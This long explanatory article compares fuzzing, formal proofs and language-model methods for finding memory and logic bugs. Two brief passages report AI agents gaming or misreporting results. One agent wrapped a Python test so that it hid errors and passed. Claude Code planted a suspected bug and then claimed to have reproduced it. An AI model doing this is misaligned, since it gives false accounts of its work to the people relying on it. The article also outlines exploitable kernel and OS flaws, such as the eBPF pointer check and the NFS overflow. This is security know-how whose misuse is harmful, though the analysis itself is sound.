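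The proofs assume a simplified computer with a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory, running a single-threaded, statically linked program. They don't cover bugs that depend on the order in which threads run, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. They also don't cover the x86-specific code in some libraries, which a RISC-V build omits, although most servers and many laptops use x86 processors.

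The restriction to one kind of processor may not last. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is harder to model, but the team believes it has published the first machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program of this kind running as a Linux process.

People still have to check that the statement matches what they meant and that the simplified computer behaves like a real one. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that the amount they must check remains very large, since it includes descriptions of both the processor and Linux. A mistake in any of it could invalidate a proof that the proof checker has accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise say that writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce.

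*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at Google DeepMind that used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's code. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that readers have to take on trust. Those 26,000 lines are a small fraction of the total, but still a lot to review by hand.

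Fuzzing can find bugs in code that a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proofs. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct. A second bug let an attacker disable the program, and jmason.ie (2026) attributes it to a missing specification. AFL and Claude otherwise had great difficulty finding errors in the verified code.

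Anthropic's proofs are less exposed to the first problem because they cover the whole compiled program, including the supporting code the compiler adds. For the same reason, they don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

### The bugs that fuzzing had left

While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

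Another bug, in a decompressor, required a rare input of about 20 MB. AFL++ limits inputs to 1 MB by default, so a fuzzer with the usual settings could never have triggered it. A tester can raise the limit, but long inputs make fuzzing very slow. To keep up the recommended 500 runs per second with a 20 MB input, the program would have to process

500 × 20 MB = 10 GB per second.

Mutation also becomes less effective on larger inputs. If the bug depends on one particular byte, a random single-byte edit hits that byte on average once in 100 tries for a 100-byte file and once in 20 million tries for a 20-million-byte file. Input length matters much less for a proof, as the loop invariant shows.

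FFmpeg's slice bug would fall within the same bounds. The 65,536 slices needed to trigger it can fit in a file well under 64 MB, so anyone verifying a harness that decodes H.264 video would have to fix the slice counter before they could complete the proof.

A finished proof shows that no crash of the listed kinds remains for that harness within the limits, which the searches of Firefox and FFmpeg could not show. The bugs fixed along the way, excluding any that the fixes themselves introduced, are therefore all the bugs of this kind that fuzzing had left there. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for some targets that needed no code changes, which means fuzzing had left no bugs of this kind in those cases.

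These harnesses may not be typical, however. Claude could not prove some other targets, and its 239 successes are few compared with the roughly 7,000 entry points on which Anthropic tests its models. Simple programs are probably easier to prove and may also have fewer bugs left, so programs that are harder to prove could have many more.

The figure of "hundreds" also needs caution because it may include mistakes in the harnesses, which are part of the compiled programs. Sheng and colleagues found faults in 9 percent of the OSS-Fuzz harnesses they checked. The total also mixes memory errors with logic errors and does not show how many an attacker could exploit.

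It is also unclear how much the proofs contributed. Claude has found bugs in Ghostscript and Firefox by reading code without proving anything, and might have found many of these the same way. Testing this would require giving Claude the same libraries and budget without asking for proofs. A fuzzing run with larger input limits and better starting files would show how many of the bugs a fuzzer could find. Neither comparison is available, so the hundreds of bugs show only what the existing fuzzing setups had missed.

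There is some reason to think that writing proofs helps. In a separate project, *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate parts of CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean. Agents tested each translated function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By the time they had covered 16 percent of CPython, the project had produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

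Andrews and Zhang explain that writing a proof requires stating exactly what a function does in odd cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary during a lookup for that object. A reader can skip such a case, but the proof checker rejects a proof that leaves it out. Andrews and Zhang had no control group without proofs.

### Seven planted bugs and the value of a clean record

Anthropic and Theorem also compared proof with random testing by planting seven bugs in a Python interpreter. The proof attempt caught all seven, while random testing caught two.

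The perfect score is not very surprising, because a planted bug that makes a program break its specification also makes the statement to be proved false, and nobody can complete a correct proof of a false statement. The proof attempt could miss a bug only if the specification didn't cover the behaviour that the bug changed. The five misses are more informative, though seven bugs are too few to estimate a rate. Random testing is also a weaker baseline than a fuzzer with coverage feedback and years of tuning, such as Fuzzilli.

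The project also used random testing to compare two Python interpreters. Claude had written an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, along with a proof that it followed a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and CPython, and the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. OpenNET says the roughly 850 programs that gave different results were known edge cases. Such a comparison can expose mistakes in the formal description, which the proof assumes is correct.

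Random testing misses bugs for a simple reason. Suppose that a program runs on a billion random inputs without crashing, which takes 23 days at 500 runs per second. If a fraction *p* of all inputs triggers a bug, the chance of missing it every time is

(1 − *p*)^1,000,000,000.

If each run independently has probability *p* of triggering a bug, the chance that a billion runs all miss it is below 5 percent only when *p* is greater than about 3 in a billion. A bug that requires one particular 32-bit number has *p* = 1 in 4.3 billion, and a billion runs would miss it 79 percent of the time.

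Coverage feedback often greatly improves a fuzzer's odds of finding a bug, but it doesn't help with bugs like the 2024 SQLite one, where it gave the fuzzer no guidance.

The rarity of the inputs that trigger a bug gives users little protection, because attackers choose their inputs. An attacker who knows which 20 MB file breaks a decompressor can use that file, even if a random file would almost never break it.

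A clean fuzzing record is therefore good evidence that no easily triggered crashes remain in the code the harness reaches, but weak evidence that no crashes remain at all. When an AI system finds a bug in a library with such a record, the harness, the size limit and the starting inputs are the first things to check. If one of these kept the fuzzer from reaching the bug, the find is better evidence of a limit in the fuzzer's settings than of a limit in fuzzing itself.

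## Logic bugs: testing software for failures that cause no crash

Anthropic's proofs for the 123 libraries show that a program exits normally, but not that its output is correct. Fuzzers have the same limitation, because a program that gives the wrong person access to a file usually doesn't crash or trigger a sanitizer report. Someone has to state what the software should do before a tool can find such a logic bug automatically.

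### An access check that passes for the wrong user

This invented function decides whether a user may read a document:

```c
bool may_read(int user, const Doc *d) {
    if (user == d->owner) return true;
    return d->shared_count > 0;
}
```

The rule is that the owner and anyone on the sharing list may read the document. But the last line checks only that the list isn't empty, so once Alice shares her document with Bob, everyone else can read it too.

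In Magma's terms, an input reaches the faulty line whenever the person asking isn't the owner. It triggers the fault if the list isn't empty but doesn't include that person. A fuzzer that picks user numbers at random would trigger the fault in almost every run with a shared document. At 500 such runs per second, it would do so a million times in about 33 minutes. It still wouldn't detect anything, because the function returns an ordinary value and touches no memory it shouldn't. FFmpeg's slice bug, by contrast, was easy to detect but hard to trigger.

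Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether an output is right. One possible oracle here is an assertion that the user is on the list, but writing it amounts to writing the function again, and a programmer who has misunderstood the rule will probably make the same mistake twice. A language model can predict the right output instead, but *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that when such a test fails, a reader can't tell whether the software or the prediction is wrong.

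### Oracles that don't need the right answer

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same input and reports any disagreement. Suppose the document system also has a search page that lists the documents each user may read and checks the sharing list correctly. The search page omits Alice's document from Carol's results, but `may_read` lets Carol open it. The disagreement proves that one of the two is wrong, but not which one. If both contain the same mistake, the test misses it.

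The second implementation can be an older version, a competitor's program, or a slow version that is easier to get right. Anthropic used differential testing when it compared CPython with its own Python interpreter. Tolmach and Klaus suggest that the formal models people now build with AI can also serve as references for fuzzing.

Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none. Sharing a document with Bob, for example, shouldn't affect Carol:

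1. Alice's document has an empty sharing list. `may_read` returns `false` for Carol.
2. Alice adds Bob to the list.
3. `may_read` now returns `true` for Carol, so the test fails.

The tester didn't have to know whether Carol should have access. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the mathematical example sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*). This holds for every *x*, so a tester can use it to expose a faulty sine function without knowing any of the function's correct values.

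The same idea works for databases. If a table has 100 rows, a tester can ask separately for the people over 30, the people who are not over 30, and the people whose age is missing. The three answers should add up to 100 rows. If they add up to 99, the tester can tell that the database has lost a row without knowing the correct answer to any of the three queries.

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and a tool generates inputs to try to find one that breaks it. QuickCheck, a Haskell tool, popularised the method in 2000, and Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) illustrates the method with a sorting function. An ordinary test checks that `[1, 3, 2]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`, while a property-based test generates many lists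 and checks that no item in the result is larger than the next.

Any correct implementation satisfies that property, but so does a function that always returns an empty list. Requiring the result to contain the same set of values as the input rules out that function. But a function that turns `[3, 1, 3]` into `[1, 3]` still passes both checks, since a set ignores repetition. The tester also has to require that each value appears as often in the result as in the input.

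### Fuzzing browsers for site-isolation bugs

Site isolation in Chrome and Firefox confines each website to its own restricted process, so that a page from one site can't get at another site's data. The central browser process has to keep track of which process belongs to which site. A mistake in this tracking may let an attacker's page read another site's cookies or run its own script on that site, even if no memory error occurs.

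A fuzzer that generates random pages cannot work out what each page should display. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) avoids this problem by putting the oracle inside the browser, where a small patch checks a condition that must hold whatever the page does. Drescher's team wrote two such oracles, the leak sanitizer and the process sanitizer, and combined them with a fuzzer that concentrates on unusual ways for sites to communicate and for users to move between them. The oracles detected four site-isolation bugs in Chrome and Firefox.

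In a simple check of this kind, the tester gives one site a cookie with a long random value that appears nowhere else. If that value turns up in the process of an unrelated site, isolation has failed. The tester can make the browser crash immediately when this happens, so that the fuzzer handles the logic bug like any other crash.

Four bugs is a small number, but Google and Mozilla have fuzzed these browsers for years. The method requires someone who knows how site isolation should work and where in the code to check it, but it doesn't require a language model. Mozilla reports that Claude found logic errors its fuzzers had missed. Those fuzzers, too, may have been limited more by the lack of a suitable check than by how well they searched.

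### Anthropic's experiment on 21 logic bugs

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of four ways to find logic bugs with a language model, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*. Two of them use the older tools:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms suspicions and tests them.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code keeps its rules, and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails. No proof checker is involved, unlike in Anthropic's Rocq proofs.
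- In model-assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks for a fuzzer.
- In model-driven symbolic execution, the model works with a symbolic execution engine.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the test set of 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression library zstd, and one in Brotli, another compression library. The model received the unfixed source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if any input gave different results in the fixed and unfixed versions. The scoring was therefore a differential test, with the fixed program as the second implementation.

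In the blind trials, the model had to infer the rule from the code. In the informed trials, the researchers told it the rule. Each method had three runs per bug, and these are the results for Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Found blind, of 21 | Found when told the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
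| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution also mostly reflects code review. The model found those bugs while reading the source, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

Supplying the rule helped the two best methods a lot, which suggests that working out the rule is a major part of the difficulty. But the hint also narrowed the search, because SQLite has to follow many rules and the researchers supplied the one that the code broke. Only someone who already knows the bug can give such a hint, which was Zalewski's objection to the Heartbleed experiment. A complete list of SQLite's rules would probably have helped less.

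The scores also don't penalize false alarms. A run could produce 999 useless inputs and succeed with the last one, so a maintainer can't infer from 11 out of 21 how many wrong reports to expect. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule, but with up to 3,000 inputs per bug, some successes may have been luck.

### Why reading the code worked better than using the tools

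Anthropic's researchers attribute the result to the models' ability to infer what code is meant to do, which lets them form and test hypotheses. This explains why code review works, but the same model also prepared the fuzzing and symbolic execution runs.

The older tools probably did worse because they add steps at which the search can fail. Suppose a PNG decoder gets the colours wrong for one rare combination of settings. A model that suspects this can write an image with those settings and submit it. To find the same bug with a fuzzer, the model has to write a check that recognises wrong colours, and the fuzzer then has to produce the rare combination. In the blind trials, the model must also guess which rule to check before the fuzzer starts.

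The model may also put less effort into reading the code when it has to prepare the tools. When it did not know the rule, it found 11 bugs by reading alone and none with the symbolic execution engine. When it knew the rule, it found 20 by reading alone and 13 with the engine.

The low fuzzing score suggests that a fuzzer may lack more than an oracle. Even when the model had the rule, the fuzzer found one bug in 21. Either the checks didn't capture the rule, or the fuzzer didn't produce inputs that trigger the bugs. Using the fixed program as the oracle would distinguish these explanations, since comparing the two programs' outputs would reveal any difference.

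With only 21 bugs, the gap between 11 and 8 could easily be luck. The gap between either of these and zero is harder to attribute to luck, but it applies only to these fuzzing and symbolic execution set-ups, not to tools that specialists have tuned for years.

Blind code review improved quickly from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The Russian news report *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) adds that Opus 5.5 found 13 and that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. Part of the improvement may therefore come from memorization.

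The runs also found 316 distinct bugs outside the test set, all in old versions of the projects. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. So other people had already found about 60 percent of the bugs, which gives a rough idea of how many would be found without this experiment. But that figure includes bugs found by any means, such as reading the code, and not just by fuzzing.

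### New bugs in macOS, Caliptra, Linux and Rust

Anthropic also used the two best methods on current software. According to Antipov, Claude found a flaw in a macOS helper program that works for Finder, the file manager, with full administrator rights. Any local user could have changed the ownership of system files and taken control of the machine. Like the invented access check, the helper performs a privileged action for the wrong person. Apple's new hardware memory protections don't help against such a bug because it involves no memory error. Apple attributed the flaw to a race condition, in which the result depends on the order of events, and has fixed it.

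A bug in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, also depended on timing. An attacker could replace a piece of firmware after Caliptra checked it but before Caliptra loaded it. The developers have fixed this bug too.

Informal proofs found more than 100 violations in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the kernel, and the verifier has to reject any that could misuse memory. One of the bugs, present since 2020, concerned a comparison between a pointer and zero. A valid 64-bit pointer is never zero, so the verifier can normally rule out the branch for "equal to zero". But it also applied this reasoning to comparisons that look only at the lower 32 bits. Take this pointer:

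0xFFFF8881 00000000

The full number isn't zero, but its lower half is, so a 32-bit comparison takes the branch that the verifier ruled out. An attacker could use this mistake to get a dangerous memory read past the verifier and gain higher privileges.

The eBPF verifier doesn't crash when it approves a program that it should have rejected. A fuzzer could still look for such errors by generating programs, running those that the verifier approves, and watching for invalid memory accesses. The rule that approved programs must not make invalid memory accesses is simple, but the tester still needs a program that exploits the verifier's mistake.

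Claude also found several dozen ways to break the type-safety guarantees of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler accepts even though the program reads freed memory. The program takes a reference to an array element but discards the array while still calculating the element's position. The bug dates from April 2019. Miri, an existing tool that checks Rust programs as they run, detects the invalid access once someone has written the program.

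Rust and eBPF both have explicit safety rules, so the model didn't have to infer the software's intended behavior. That may be why informal proofs suited them. The proofs found all 21 bugs in the informed trials but only eight in the blind ones.

People still had to check the results. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, isn't a Rust expert, so he asked Rust developers to verify the example before he filed it. Faisal reports that other candidates are still waiting for such checks, which are meant to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

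### Rules for 100 Python packages

A model can also write the rules and leave the search to an ordinary testing tool. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that does this with the testing tool Hypothesis. It reads a Python module's code and documentation, proposes properties the module should have, and writes tests for them. The agent then considers whether the software or the test is at fault for each failure, and whether each passing test was any good. One test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that hid every error. After the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test exposed a bug.

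The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 packages. They chose 30 packages by hand, half of them from Python's standard library, and picked the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded packages. The agent produced 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each.

One report concerned NumPy, the main Python library for numerical computing, whose function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although the distribution allows only positive values. A rounding problem caused this, and NumPy's maintainers merged a fix. Another function should have split a dictionary into successive pieces, but it returned the first piece repeatedly. The agent caught this with the rule that the pieces should combine into the original dictionary. Neither bug causes a crash, and random testing found each one once there was a rule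 to check.

Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports and judged 56 percent to be valid bugs, and 32 percent to be valid and worth reporting. With a sample this small, the share of all reports that are valid could be anywhere from 42 to 70 percent. The researchers then had the model rank all the reports with a better scoring guide, and 18 of the 21 with the top score were valid.

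The 56 percent is probably a little generous, because the researchers drew the sample from the 80 percent of reports that scored highest on an earlier guide. If none of the remaining reports were valid, the overall share would be

0.8 × 56 percent ≈ 45 percent,

and the cost per valid bug would rise from the $9.93 that Maaz and colleagues calculate to about $12. Human time costs much more than that. In a later phase, three outside experts checked the most serious candidates, with an average of an hour of review per bug.

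The reviewers often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For many of these reports, it isn't obvious even to people what the software should do.

In one rejected report, the agent assumed, sensibly but wrongly, that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. For the older Julian calendar it sometimes didn't, and the maintainers explained that this was intended because that calendar differs from the modern Gregorian one. Python works out weekdays by the Gregorian calendar, so a Julian date can appear to fall on the wrong day.

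The agent also expected `LookupDict`, an object in the web library `requests`, to behave like a Python dictionary, since both its name and its code suggest it is one. Someone had made the same complaint in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that the object wasn't meant to behave like a dictionary.

### LISA and three hours of OSS-Fuzz

LISA, a system by Yang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to C and C++ libraries. A model first writes short programs that call a library's functions in varied orders. A stronger model then adds assertions at intervals, based on the library's documentation and patterns observed in earlier runs. For a compression function, an assertion might check that the bytes consumed and the bytes remaining add up to the size of the input. This catches miscounted bytes without predicting the compressed output.

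People help to prepare the rules. In a test on 20 functions, two programmers needed about five minutes per function.

LISA keeps only assertions that hold when it runs them on a reference version of the library. If one fails, the model gets up to five attempts to weaken, correct or remove it. If it still fails, LISA flags a possible bug for a person to check. The repairs eliminate many wrong rules but could also eliminate correct ones. In the invented access check, the model might start with the rule that only the owner and people on the list can read a document. When that rule fails because Carol gets access, the model could weaken it to "anyone can read a document with a non-empty list", which describes the bug.

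To measure detection, Yang and colleagues put 25 old logic bugs back into five libraries. A test counted as detecting a bug if it passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one. LISA detected nine more of the bugs than CITYWALK, an earlier model-based test generator. But someone searching for an unknown bug has no fixed version to check the rules on.

The comparison with OSS-Fuzz measures only coverage. Yang and colleagues ran libFuzzer on the official OSS-Fuzz harnesses for three hours and gave LISA the same time:

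| Library | Lines: OSS-Fuzz | Lines: LISA | Branches: OSS-Fuzz | Branches: LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 42% | 77% | 46% | 69% |
| re2 | 30% | 40% | 32% | 47% |
| zlib | 66% | 73% | 53% | 60% |
| libpcap | 26% | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| lcms | 45% | 49% | 34% | 28% |
| libpng | 23% | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| SQLite | 35% | 31% | 27% | 22% |
| Average | 38% | 45% | 34% | 39% |

OSS-Fuzz covered more of SQLite and libpng on both measures, and more branches of the colour library lcms. Much of the code in SQLite and libpng interprets complicated input, so varying the input probably helps more there than calling additional functions. LISA did best on cJSON, the smallest library. Without cJSON, LISA's average lead in branch coverage shrinks from about five percentage points to two.

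Three hours is also very short by OSS-Fuzz's standards, and coverage is a poor measure of how well a tool finds logic bugs. A fairer test would add LISA's assertions to the OSS-Fuzz harnesses and count the bugs found.

### Are logic bugs beyond the older tools?

Yang and colleagues note that some researchers have called functional bugs "machine un-auditable". The site-isolation bugs in Chrome and Firefox are evidence against this, as are the Python bugs, which Hypothesis caught by generating inputs much as a fuzzer does. In these cases, the tools lacked a rule to check. Programmers could have written the rules without AI, but Maaz and colleagues say that property-based testing has remained less popular than ordinary tests because meaningful properties are hard to identify. A model can write these rules, as it can write missing harnesses, where people could have done so but mostly hadn't.

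For other bugs, a rule isn't enough. Anthropic's fuzzer found only one of 21 when the model had the rule, so finding most of those bugs also required a better check or an input that the fuzzer didn't produce. SQLite's developers already test it very heavily, so the logic bugs that remain are presumably harder to trigger than the one in the dictionary function.

Models now often infer the rule themselves. In the blind trials, Mythos 5 found about half of the bugs and Mythos 5.2 about 70 percent, though they may have remembered some of them. In the Python study, which gives the best count of how often models get rules wrong, 44 percent of the sampled reports were invalid. The study used a 2025 model, so current ones may do better.

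Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes making models write down their assumptions and then fuzzing those assumptions. This can quickly expose an assumption that the program violates, but someone still has to decide whether to correct the program or the assumption.

Even a demonstration that seems to confirm a bug may need checking. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, by an engineer at the database company Materialize, describes how Claude Code added the suspected bug to the program and then claimed to have reproduced it. Materialize has found hundreds of bugs with language models and relies on its existing test frameworks to verify them. The engineer still opens each bug report by hand.

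## Which classes of vulnerability each method reaches

A fuzzer would constantly trigger the faulty access check in `may_read` without reporting anything. It would almost never trigger FFmpeg's stray write, though it would report the write if it did. The table below compares the methods on nine classes of bug, using Magma's terms for the step at which a fuzzer fails. The fuzzer is general-purpose, such as AFL++ or libFuzzer, with AddressSanitizer and a typical harness. "Not measured" means none of the contests, experiments and searches described so far gives separate results for that class.

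| Class | Step that fails for a fuzzer | Symbolic execution | Specialised tools | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow memory errors | Usually none | Finds them in small programs | Sanitizers | Models find many, but a plain fuzzer found 30 of DARPA's 40 planted C bugs |
| Code no harness reaches | Reach | Needs a harness too | Harness generators | SQLite bug of 2024; OpenSSL bug found with a generated harness |
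| Exact-value conditions | Trigger | Solves most, but not cryptographic hashes | Compilers that split comparisons; concolic execution | A model wrote the encrypted message that a curl bug required |
| Large counts or inputs | Trigger | Path explosion in loops | Format-specific generators; proofs | FFmpeg, V8 and Firefox bugs that require more than 65,535 items |
| Long sequences of dependent steps | Reach or trigger | Path explosion, unless a harness sets up the state | syzkaller; protocol fuzzers | OpenBSD's SACK bug; Linux file-sharing bugs |
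| Concurrency | Trigger | Every thread order adds paths (not measured) | Race detectors; tools that control thread order | Individual bugs in Firefox, Caliptra and Linux; success rate not measured |
| Injection | Detect | Can solve for an attack string, given a rule (not measured) | Taint tracking; web scanners | Not measured |
| Access control | Detect | Needs the rule (not measured) | Replay with two accounts; checks inside the program | macOS helper flaw; web applications not measured |
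| Cryptographic misuse or timing | Detect | Can compare runs with different secrets (not measured) | Test vectors; constant-time checkers | Not measured |

### Limits of principle and limits of practice

Many of these failures come from how the fuzzer was set up and run. It would find the bug if someone wrote a harness, raised a size limit, switched on another sanitizer or gave it more machine time. For example, the SQLite harness lacked `generate_series`, and the decompressor fails only on a 20 MB input.

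When the specification is missing, more machine time can't make up for it. Suppose two companies run the same program, which shows every employee a list of salaries. One company publishes salaries internally, and the other keeps them secret. The program is correct at the first and has a serious vulnerability at the second, so no tool that examines only the code can be right about both. A language model can't either, unless it can infer the rule from names, comments or documentation. A person who knows the rule can write it down as a check.

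The FFmpeg slice-count bug is harder to classify. Random mutation could in theory produce a file that triggers it, but would take far too long. It makes more sense to call this a practical limit, because a generator that varies the number of slices would remove most of the difficulty.

Models can ease the practical limits without finding any bugs themselves. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers at Trail of Bits used a model to build a fuzzing lab covering dozens of entry points in less than a day, which they estimate would ordinarily take at least several weeks. The model also wrote code to fuzz several implementations of the same protocol against one another. OpenAI reports the time saved but not how many bugs the lab found.

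### How syzkaller tests a kernel

An operating system's kernel receives most of its input as system calls, and many calls work only after certain others. A program can't read a file, for instance, until it has opened it. A fuzzer that sent random numbers to the kernel would mostly get error codes back.

The fuzzer syzkaller therefore works from descriptions of the calls. In simplified form, three of them look like this:

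```
open(file filename, flags flags[open_flags]) fd
read(fd fd, buf buffer[out], count len[buf])
close(fd fd)
```

The first line means that `open` returns an `fd`, a number that identifies an open file. The other two calls take an `fd` as input. To test `read`, syzkaller can call `open` first and pass the resulting `fd` to `read`. It then mutates the sequence by adding or removing calls, changing arguments and splicing in parts of other sequences, using coverage from the kernel as feedback. It runs the sequences in virtual machines, which it can restart after a crash.

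This solves part of the problem of dependent steps, but only for interfaces that someone has described. Dependent steps can remain a problem, as in a bug that Claude found in Linux's NFS file server. Triggering it requires two cooperating clients (AI Beat, 2026). The first locks a file and gives a very long owner ID. When the second requests the same lock, the server denies the request and stores its reply, which includes the first client's ID, in a 112-byte buffer. The protocol allows IDs of up to 1,024 bytes, so the ID alone can exceed the buffer by 912 bytes.

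The mistake dated from March 2003 and had survived fuzzing campaigns. But a harness with two clients and variable ID lengths could trigger it without an improbable value, and the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer should detect the overflow. Two bugs in ksmbd, another file server in the Linux kernel, are similar. According to *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes*, a client triggers them by sending several operations in one request. The first nearly fills the reply buffer, and the next writes past its end. A fuzzer that understands the protocol could build such requests, so all three bugs point to gaps in how people set up their tests more than to limits of fuzzing itself.

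### Bugs that depend on the order of threads

Race conditions are hard to trigger because threads can run in so many different orders. Suppose that two threads each perform 10 steps. They can interleave in

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways,

and with 50 steps each the number is about 10²⁹. A bug may appear in only a few of these orders. Coverage gives little guidance, because the same lines can run in every order. Symbolic execution has the same difficulty on top of its usual path explosion, since each order of the threads may lead to different paths.

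syzkaller looks for races by running calls on separate threads so that they overlap. It relies on luck for the exact timing, but the Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer, or KCSAN, improves the odds. KCSAN picks some memory accesses, briefly delays the thread at each one, and watches whether another thread touches the same memory in the meantime. It reports unsynchronised accesses even if they do no damage in that run.

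However, KCSAN does not report races in which every access is synchronised. For example, a program may check a file under a lock, release the lock, and then take it again to load the file. An attacker can replace the file between the two steps, as in the Caliptra bug.

Other tools control the order of the threads directly. *Testing race conditions with memory access tracing and stack-based delay injection* (Horn, 2026) describes one for Linux. The tool records each thread's memory accesses, then looks for pairs that touch the same memory and include at least one write. It tests every order in which one thread pauses, the other runs, and the first resumes. If the second thread finishes during the pause, two threads of 10 steps have only 18 such orders, because the pause can fall in any of nine gaps in either thread. This keeps the search manageable but misses bugs that require more switches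 between threads. Horn intends the kernel part to be usable by fuzzers as well, but the software to connect it to one does not exist yet.

A rediscovery experiment on SQLite suggests how much this kind of control can help. In 2026, SQLite's developers fixed a race in its write-ahead log, which records changes before they go into the main database file. The bug dated from 2010, and the developers had never reproduced it without adding special code. Antithesis sells a service that tests software in a simulated environment where it can vary and replay the order of events. One of its engineers had Claude prepare the faulty version for this service, with a simple workload and standard checks, such as whether any committed data disappears. The service found the bug in 15 minutes, and the fixed version passed.

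The engineer knew which part of SQLite contained the bug and pointed the workload at it, so Zalewski's objection to the Heartbleed experiment applies too. The experiment was also a vendor's test of its own product. Still, a tester could have written the same workload and checks without knowing about the bug. SQLite's own fuzzer mutates queries and database files, which doesn't help find a bug that depends on when two operations overlap.

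Models can find race conditions by reading code. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 found a flaw in ksmbd without tools or an agent framework. The flaw allowed one thread to free a user's record while another thread was still using it. Anthropic also reports that some of Mythos Preview's Linux exploits relied on subtle race conditions.

Proving that a suspected race is real remains difficult. Open Source Summit North America's *Automating Linux kernel analysis* (2026) describes an agent that worked out the cause of a race from a crashed kernel's memory. Reproducing the crash required changing the kernel to give the second thread more time to interfere. Horn, who finds most bugs by reading code, often has to add such delays by hand. A model that reads code can suspect a race without trying the enormous number of possible thread orders, but it still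 needs a way to control the timing to test its suspicion.

### OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws

The largest set of kernel bugs found with a language model comes from OpenAI. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported 948 Linux vulnerabilities that let a local user gain higher privileges. All came from one run of an automated system, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes the stages:

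1. Scout agents choose promising parts of the kernel.
2. Analyst agents read that code and flag suspicious logic.
3. Other agents try to reproduce each flaw in a virtual machine. They succeeded for 1,724 flaws.
4. Exploit agents try to gain administrator rights despite the kernel's defences. They succeeded for 948 of the 1,724, or 55 percent.
5. Agents draft patches for people to review.

A working exploit that gives an ordinary user administrator rights is strong evidence of a bug, whether the cause is a memory error, a race or a missing permission check. The 948 findings are therefore much less likely to be false alarms than SAILOR's 379 crashes, which might require conditions that no real program creates. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), people also reviewed the findings before reporting them to the kernel's maintainers.

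It is less clear how many of the flaws were new. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. If that share applies to the 948, about 630 were not being publicly discussed. The syzbot service publishes the crashes that syzkaller finds, so some of the publicly discussed flaws may have come from syzkaller. Neither OpenAI's summary of the run nor Slashdot's report mentions a comparison with syzkaller's findings.

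Such a comparison should be possible, because OpenAI can reproduce each flaw. Researchers could match the flaws against syzbot's public reports, including unfixed crashes. They could also run syzkaller on the same kernel version. At the assumed price of 4 cents per core-hour, $1.2 million would buy 30 million core-hours, or about 3,400 years on a single core. But Linux has already had years of continuous fuzzing, so the extra time would probably yield less than those figures suggest unless someone also described more kernel interfaces for syzkaller to test.

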